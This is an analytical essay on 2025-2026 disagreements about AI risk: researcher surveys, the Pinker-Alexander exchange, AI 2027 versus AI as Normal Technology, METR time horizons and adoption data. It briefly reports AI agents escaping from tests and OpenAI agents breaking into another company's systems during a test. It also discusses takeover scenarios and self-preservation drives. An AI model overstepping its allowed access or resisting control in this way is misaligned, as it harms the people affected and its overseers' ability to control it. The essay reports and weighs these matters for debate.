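Field sees two outlooks in the answers. People who regard AI as a controllable tool tend to think that we can switch it off, that the risks are overstated and that AGI should come soon. People who regard it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and want more caution. The pattern is plausible but looser than it sounds, because Field counted any correlation of 0.25 or more as a link. At 0.25, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many people must hold a mixture. In the table, 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think the risks are overstated, so at least a fifth seem to think both.

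Many respondents didn't know the standard arguments. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence, the fourth step in Bostrom's argument, or had heard only the name. (Field writes in the summary that just 21% had heard of it, which is inconsistent with this figure.) The least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that explaining them would help. It might, but the worry could easily have come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The most worried knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

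The safety researchers are the weakest part of the sample. Most came through a fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field was affiliated with. Their nine average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

### Half of researchers and a one-in-ten chance

AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-term effects of AI, ran a much larger survey. In 2024 it questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major conferences, most of them academics, and it published the results in September 2026. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He uses these figures to argue that AI companies didn't invent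 the fear of extinction.

The wording covers more than extinction, so someone who expects people to survive in comfort while machines make all the important decisions could reasonably give a high figure.

Small changes in wording also matter. In AI Impacts' previous survey, from 2023, the median was between 5% and 10% depending on how the question was worded, and the average was between 15% and 20%, as Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* notes. The median was 5% for AI causing the outcome in any way, but 10% among respondents asked for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause it. Losing control can't be the likelier cause, since it is only one way AI could cause extinction. Evidently many respondents had no settled estimate and produced one when asked. The averages are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large figures, so "the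 typical researcher" and "researchers on average" describe quite different levels of worry.

Most people who receive such surveys don't answer them. The response rate was about 15% in 2023, and 10% for Field's survey. Suppose half the respondents to a survey see at least a 10% chance of disaster. If researchers with that view are twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, only a third of the profession holds it, which is still a large minority. The bias could also run the other way, since worried researchers may be tired of the question and reply less often.

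A median p(doom) is good evidence that a profession takes a danger seriously, but weak evidence of how large the danger is. Agreement among 1,580 people would be impressive if each had examined different evidence, but most of them know the same few arguments and the same models, or have hardly studied the subject. Nobody can check how well calibrated they are, either. A weather forecaster who says "10%" on a hundred days should see rain on about ten of them, but nobody can count how often humanity goes extinct. A 2025 check by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that accuracy on nearer-term questions doesn't help to choose between high and low figures.

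The press often treats such figures as measurements. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, and Hinton told the BBC this was "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* rightly criticises journalists for hardly asking where the figure came from. It also argues that the real objection is to how the industry frames the issue, not to the probabilities. But a government deciding whether to restrict AI has to judge the odds, and its judgement is harder to examine if it doesn't state a number.

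### Breaking arguments into premises

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined what people say when they have time to explain themselves. They took interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast and used a group of language models to split each opinion into a conclusion and its premises. They sorted the premises into five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

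This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each. For about three-quarters of them, the models had to infer at least one premise the speaker never stated. Pessimists' arguments had slightly more premises on average than optimists' (5.85 compared with 5.47).

The researchers then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions by different speakers and had the models judge whether one person could hold both. The conclusions conflicted in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, 37% on jobs, and 26% on the effects of AI on human relationships. Optimists and pessimists about jobs are often talking about different things, while those about extinction usually contradict each other.

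Optimists and pessimists mostly contradict each other about forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun argued that breakthroughs have always brought countermeasures, that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AIs much as spam filters block junk mail, and that new methods spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts his p(doom) at 99%, compared lasting control of a superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine. He argued that the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more while the system rewrote itself, and that people would get no second chance. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

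Values and definitions matter more in the debate over AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cited measured reductions in loneliness. More data won't settle her disagreement with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, who didn't dispute the reductions but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner is the good those measurements are supposed to track.

Koçak and colleagues conclude that the dispute over extinction isn't primarily moral. Their evidence supports this for disagreements about how large the risk is, but is less convincing for disagreements about what to do about it. Podcast guests are unlikely to defend extinction, so their agreement that it would be bad is weak evidence that they share values. Two people who both put the risk at 5% could still disagree, because of their values, about whether curing diseases sooner is worth that risk. Speakers were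 also more likely to leave values unstated than any other type of premise. The sample is limited to guests Fridman chose. Each conclusion also appears in dozens of pairs, so the thousands of conflicting pairs don't amount to thousands of separate disagreements.

### Is the dispute really about history?

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, ask why some people, whom they call transformationalists, expect AGI to remake society while sceptics don't, leaving aside whether AGI would be good or bad. They think the dispute is mainly about how technology has developed in the past and what that allows anyone to predict, and has less to do with AI than most participants suppose. They trace it to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and what path its development follows.

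In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams saw that coal extraction kept doubling and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from it. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that by 2025 at the latest progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". In 1983 Vernor Vinge wrote that people could be surer of the singularity than of the process that would produce it. Kurzweil agreed with critics that every technology eventually levels off, but argued that the next one takes over and climbs more steeply, so the overall curve keeps rising.

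Fisher and Severini distinguish this "strong" view that transformation is inevitable from a "weak" view that it is only likely. Bostrom took the weak view in 2009, when he made his prediction conditional on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible. Fisher and Severini argue that the strong view carries a heavy burden of proof and can be partly self-fulfilling. If a company believes that AGI is coming whatever anyone does, it has a strong reason to try to build it first.

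The other studies support part of this. The institute's sceptics expected slower change, LeCun's point about countermeasures is a claim about the history of technology, and 42% of Field's respondents thought AGI too distant to worry about. But much of the disagreement is about AI itself. Field's two outlooks divide over whether future systems will have goals of their own and whether people will be able to switch them off. Yampolskiy's argument about bugs does not depend on the history of the Industrial Revolution. The institute's sceptics agreed that AI would probably overtake people this century, but still put the chance of catastrophe at about one in a thousand.

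So the thesis best explains the divide between people who expect a transformation and people who don't. It explains less of the quarrel between optimists and pessimists, which Fisher and Severini chose to leave out. They also go too far in calling these disagreements subjective, because a prediction that a trend will continue or stall can turn out to be wrong. One such prediction had been disputed for years before it led to a public quarrel in 2026.

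### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has long doubted that AI will destroy humanity, while Alexander thinks it might. In 2022 they discussed language models by email with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and others. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, and Pinker's side by its blunders.

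On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he considered formal debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied within weeks of his challenge, and Pinker wrote a much longer answer in November. Sorting their arguments into disputes about concepts, facts and the burden of proof shows which of each man's claims are well supported.

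Pinker first objects that pessimists treat intelligence as a quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people and on to an all-knowing machine. He says any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answers with a joke paper from 2017 that "proved" machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions. A snake is longer than a person but not as tall, yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than either. A vague word can still be useful in extreme cases, and Alexander is right that the vagueness of "intelligence" doesn't rule out a machine that surpasses us at everything. That vagueness also allows for a long period in which machines are brilliant at mathematics and poor at much else. Alexander accepts that this describes AI today, but he expects machines to eventually overtake people in the areas where AI is now weak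 too.

Behind this is the factual question of whether AI gets better at everything together. Alexander cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He also notes that Pinker had doubted since 2019 that the models would improve much, and that in 2022 Pinker and Marcus were unimpressed with GPT-3 because it failed to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do the sum. Alexander was clearly right on this question, and Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated language models, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of his letter.

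But his single factor is weaker evidence than he suggests. The models in such studies have similar designs and learn from similar text, so it isn't surprising that the larger ones do better on most tests, and no test measures the ability to overpower humanity. Pinker also pointed out that any mind is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment, which the single factor doesn't address. A machine that thought a thousand times faster than a biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow. This could slow a takeover considerably, but it wouldn't make one impossible.

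Pinker (2026) gets a date wrong in his second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He points out that the most likely year in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, is only six weeks away. But 2027 was the forecast for the arrival of very capable AI, not for the end of the world. In the passage Pinker quotes, the AI releases its biological weapons in mid-2030.

Pinker also objects that stories like the paperclip machine confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and assume a system that pursues one goal obsessively. Omohundro had answered the first point, which is conceptual, in 2008. Resources are useful to a machine even if it has no desire for power. Whether real systems will pursue goals so relentlessly is a factual question, and the AI agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence about it.

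Alexander and Pinker disagree most about the burden of proof. Alexander's default assumption is that each generation of models will be better than the last. He accepts that progress will level off one day, but sees no good argument that it will do so just before AI reaches human ability. Pinker puts the burden on the people who predict disaster. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that they build long chains of reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

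Bostrom's argument for catastrophe has five steps. If each step has an 80% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 33% chance of being right. At 50% each, the chance is about 3%. A person can therefore think every step is more likely than not and still think the conclusion is improbable. But catastrophe could also happen in some other way, and the argument that all will be well also depends on several assumptions, such as that engineers will notice a dangerous goal in time and that their employers will let them fix it.

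Both men are partly right. A trend that has lasted since 2019 puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts that it is about to stop, but not on someone who doubts that a more capable machine would kill everybody, because that also depends on the machine's goals and opportunities. Alexander has much better evidence that the trend will continue than any he could offer that such a machine would kill everybody.

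Some participants dispute what should count as proof. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world but offer no standard argument or single text for them to answer. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the outcome. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had anticipated years before that people would accept only empirical evidence. If pessimists are right, the decisive evidence would come too late to use, so indirect evidence has to count for something. In return, pessimists should say which results would make them less worried, as the institute's participants did when they estimated the value of cruxes.

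Alexander's odds that AI will wipe out humanity have ranged from one in five to one in three. Pinker remarks that this is higher than the odds of Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028, and links to a prediction market. The comparison is unfair to Alexander, but it shows what his odds lack. Traders in that market risk their own money and will find out in 2028 who was right, whereas nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. In the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) credits Pinker with calling such odds "moods with decimal points". The phrase undersells them a little, because a person who says 25% can be held to it and will have to explain why new evidence did or didn't change the figure.

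Robbins also notes that the two agree on a lot. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and recommends careful engineering with independent oversight, legal accountability and human control. Alexander wants more safety research and international agreements to slow AI down. Pinker also argues that talk of doom does nothing to reduce the dangers he worries about and may make them harder to deal with. That factual claim about how people respond to warnings could be true even if Alexander's odds are right.

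## 2025 and 2026: rival forecasts of speed and benefit, compared with results

*AI 2027*, the scenario whose dates Pinker misread, came out in April 2025. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay predicting decades of gradual change rather than a sudden transformation. Arguments about how fast AI will transform society now often start from one of these two texts, and both make claims specific enough to check.

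### How automated coding could lead to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. Its authors are the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. They quantified the feedback loop that I. J. Good described in 1965.

OpenBrain first builds AI that writes code. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. But its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would with people working alone.

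Research might speed up far less than coding does, because coding is only part of the work. If coding took up three-quarters of research time and became instantaneous, the other quarter would take as long as before, so research could go at most four times as fast. (The scenario's own figure comes from a more complicated estimate.) The rest of the work includes waiting for experiments and judging which ones are worth running. In the scenario, OpenBrain therefore uses its coders to build exercises that train AI in research judgement, and by the end of 2027 its systems surpass people at every task.

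The speed-up applies only to algorithms, which the authors think account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power. If algorithmic progress goes four times as fast and progress from computing power continues at the same pace, overall progress goes 2.5 times as fast. They also expect research to reach limits. If ordinary research would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, research at a hundred times the speed would run out after 18 to 37 days.

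The title *AI 2027* makes the forecast sound firmer than it was. At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but each thought a later date more likely than not. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He accepts that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but thinks a specific story is more useful than a vague one.

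### Why better models might change society slowly

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. It separates the invention of a method from the products people build with it, the decision to use those products, and the slower changes in organisations and laws that make them worth using. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which have the same title, use programming as an example. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early users make simple apps with it, and software tailored to each person may come later.

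Electricity went through the same stages. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the productivity statistics showed little benefit. Factory owners saw large gains only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Progress is also slower where mistakes do serious harm. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do because they suspect an infection. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because letting them learn by trial and error would have caused crashes. A program can learn chess that way in a few hours by playing itself.

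Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distrust exam results as evidence of economic change. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mainly tests knowledge of the law. Much of lawyers' work has no single correct answer and is hard to score.

But not every delay lasts for decades. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users chose one on a typical day, according to O'Reilly. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Use of reasoning models rose dramatically, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Companies can remove some barriers by redesigning a product, but not those that require an organisation such as a hospital to change how it works.

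In the same newsletter, they say their theory would still hold even if AI improved itself, because many limits on AI's effects lie outside the technology. This makes the theory hard to refute by pointing to new capabilities. They argue that readers shouldn't doubt it because of a breakthrough or believe it because of a disappointing model. Their position is consistent, but it leaves the speed of adoption as the main test, and people can disagree about that for years.

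They did offer two tests of capability, predicting that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction already looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat champion debaters at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't settle the matter, because giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests.

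Their claim that risks arise more when companies deploy AI than when they develop it also looks weaker, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026.

### What the authors agreed on

In July 2025, writers of the two texts attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Five of them then worked on a joint statement with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini.

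*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, 2025) defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and at lower cost. All five agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that nothing would be normal if it arrived within ten years. They thought it probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, although Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen considered this only slightly more likely than not. All five also thought that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029.

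Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect strong AGI to follow quickly once AI automates its own research inside a company. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would require long experience in the outside world, which no laboratory can speed up. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years, but concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to automate its own research.

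The five authors make different forecasts but support similar policies. They want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models, and the law to protect whistleblowers. None would let current AI run nuclear weapons, data centres or technology companies on its own. They also agree that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it. In *AI 2027*, only OpenBrain's leaders, a small team, some officials and Chinese spies know what the company's best model can do. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could still object to a company keeping its test results secret.

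### A forecast graded by its authors

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. At that pace, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to January 2027 would become about 32, so the takeoff would start at the end of 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. After accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff, they expected the takeoff to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

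The 65% figure is less precise than it looks. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably averaged over categories of prediction, because seven of their fifteen predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all fifteen would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. Their results for the length of coding tasks depend even more on the method. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve published in 2025, which contained an error.

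They clearly missed on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes problems in real software. They predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. Flaws in the test may explain part of the gap. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the test, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that reject correct answers, as The Decoder explains in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the test, so a model that solved every problem without having seen the answers in training might have scored only about 84%.

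Lifland and Kokotajlo were too optimistic about how much AI was helping researchers. A reply on the AI Futures Project (2026) blog says their estimate of that help for late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. After they wrote the scenario, METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, but believed they had been faster. Those tools are now badly out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a reason for caution about a later survey in which Anthropic's staff typically reported that AI doubled their coding output.

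The scenario did better on revenue. It predicted $18 billion a year for the leading company by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It predicted $55 billion for 2026, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) suggests that Anthropic passed this by the end of July, though the report relies on one unnamed person. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that survey respondents expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned in 2025. These results count against the idea that customers would be slow to pay for AI, and so against Narayanan and Kapoor, although a few heavy users can account for a lot of revenue.

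### From half a day to a month

Much of the case for short timelines rests on METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's was 3.5 minutes in 2023 and GPT-5's was 214 minutes in August 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours.

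AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, must double about 3.8 times to grow from 12 hours to a month of work, or 167 hours (log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8). METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but more recent estimates are closer to four. At four months per doubling, AI would reach the one-month horizon in about 15 months, around May 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 27 months, until around May 2028.

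The result depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 20% shorter, reaching a month would take less than six weeks longer at the faster rate. The required reliability also matters more than the starting point. If the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are a fifth as long as those it completes 50% of the time, reaching month-long tasks at 80% reliability would take 2.3 more doublings, or another nine months at the faster rate.

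Even the faster trend is too slow for the original scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that in a typical run of their 2025 model, AI can complete tasks of about three working weeks (120 hours) with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Starting from 12 hours in February and doubling every four months, the horizon would reach about 68 hours by December, at only 50% reliability. To meet the scenario's dates, the doubling time would have to keep shrinking.

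METR may not be able to tell whether they do. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Any precise curve plotted through later models is therefore a guess.

Reaching a one-month horizon would also not mean that AGI had arrived. METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly come from one field, whereas AGI would also have to do jobs in which people disagree about what counts as success. The horizon doesn't measure whether a model can learn a job over several months or win the trust of colleagues. A model that fails half its month-long projects would be a poor employee, but it could still be very valuable where mistakes are easy to spot, because a company could run ten copies and keep the best result.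 The steep rise in time horizons is good evidence for the coding part of *AI 2027*, but it doesn't show how much other work AI can take over.

### From coding to research

By early 2026 Claude was writing 70 to 90% of the code Anthropic used to develop future models, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. This looks very much like the coding automation *AI 2027* predicted for the same period. The article also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected useful "AI research interns" by September.

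OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own assessment, its system had reached a research milestone that the company had defined. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still choose the priorities. But more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

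In an outside check, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but these are consistent with AI having sped up coding but not judgement.

The same gap affects former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's well-known 2024 prediction that models would do the work of AI researchers by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks the prediction as still open, because AI agents are strong at coding but nobody has shown they can carry out a whole research project unaided.

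### Forecasts of AGI

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, pushed back its forecast dates for advanced AI during 2025, then brought them forward. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later update made the group's dates slightly earlier again. *Import AI 448* (Clark, 2026) reports a similar change by Ajeya Cotra, a longtime forecaster of AI progress. She made predictions for 2026 on 14 January, and within two months she thought those about software were much too conservative.

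Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026. The panel's standard for AGI required AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The table compares the panel's dates with those of the scenario's authors and of Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

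| Who made the forecast, and when | What they expect | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 |
| Larsen, November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2033 |
| Lifland, November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2035 |
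| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Panel of experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The last two dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and would be later without that assumption. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

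The panel's dates favour Narayanan and Kapoor, but the institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Progress on benchmarks may not carry over to the workplace, so the experts could still be right about some office jobs. Even so, their record on benchmarks is a reason not to take much reassurance from the 2050 date.

### More use, and less extra output

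Adoption has been closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. They cite researchers who found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. Those researchers estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The figures imply that AI made each hour of use about a quarter more productive, so a tool can help its users a good deal while hardly affecting national output.

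Since then the share of American firms using AI has grown steadily, from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, half of all firms would use AI by about 2031, which would be faster than electrification but much slower than the sudden change that *AI 2027* describes. However, the figure counts a bakery and a bank equally and doesn't measure how much either one uses AI. A few companies could therefore automate a great deal while the share barely rose.

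Optimists promise that AI will be widely used and will make people far more productive. The best recent test of the productivity claim comes from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Programmers still have to review and test the extra code, and people have to want the resulting software.

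Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Optimists can reasonably answer that factories also got little from electricity at first, and that download counts miss programs companies write for their own use. But if AI's benefits arrive only after years of reorganisation, as electricity's did, a short delay in releasing models does less harm than Andreessen claimed when he called such delays murder. Optimists who use electricity to explain disappointing productivity figures also accept much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

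### Discoveries

The promise of faster science has better evidence, at least in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to decide which of the 722 manuscripts matter.

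These results count against both sets of forecasters. In their joint statement less than a year earlier, Kapoor and colleagues all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently at the start of 2029. If the proofs hold up and mathematics counts as science, AI has probably made such a discovery more than two years before that date.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a model can test a proof entirely on a computer. Biology is harder. In September Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as the New York Times reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Claude may still have contributed something useful, but the dispute makes it hard to tell how much time Claude saved.

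Neither the proofs nor the enzymes are medicines, and new drugs still need trials in people. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that societies won't, and shouldn't, let such experiments speed up without limit. Human trials are where the optimists' largest promise, the lives AI could save, remains least tested.

### Short timelines in both camps

Expecting AGI soon does not reliably separate pessimists from optimists. Kokotajlo expects it soon and is a pessimist, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is harder to classify. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) writes that he has reluctantly come to believe that AI research will be automated from end to end, and he doubts that society is ready, yet he continues to help run a company that is trying to automate it. According to The Decoder, in May he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028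 at about 60%.

Others expect the same thing with more enthusiasm. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 plan for American leadership in AI, predicts in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will soon grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Huang, whose company sells AI chips, says AGI is already here.

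Companies have a reason to announce early dates, since investors will pay more for a business that may soon automate most office work. But Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, also expects AGI soon, so commercial interest can't explain every short timeline. People who expect AGI later aren't necessarily optimists either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change but warn that AI will bring the familiar harms of earlier technologies, including inequality. In their view, a slower timetable leaves governments more time to act on what companies are doing with AI now.

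## 2025: experiments and arguments on whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Timnit Gebru and other present-harms critics had made much the same charge that spring, and Gebru would make it again in 2026. *Big bang, low bar*, a commentary on the editorial, notes that the question of extinction had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley Park summit that November. Few people tried to answer before 2025 whether this attention was taken away from other concerns.

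### The argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, gathered versions of the distraction claim from editorials, blogs and interviews and rebuilt it as a formal argument. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so at least one of them has a side in the dispute.) The first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

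- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate discussions of AI policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their bills on AI that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts people from addressing the real harms AI causes today. The premises imply that it does distract them, so anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject a premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

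Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused this growth. They offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. They are probably right about the boom as a whole, but the critics have a better case about the earlier history. Fear of AGI helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic and to find DeepMind's first backers, so it influenced which companies could receive the money later. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues more broadly that when wealthy people in the global North dwell on existential risk, they intensify investment in the digital economy at the expense of the global South. This argument depends on the same unproven causal link between talk of extinction and investment.

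On the second effect, Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives were not the only people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and that executives' money would give them influence whatever the subject. They add that the tobacco and energy industries have usually played down the dangers of their products. This comparison helps the critics more than Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge, because a company can warn about a product it might build one day and still play down the dangers of the one it sells. The premise that executives wanted self-regulation is also wrong about some of them. Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing, which carried a danger of regulatory capture that Swoboda and colleagues don't address in their reply.

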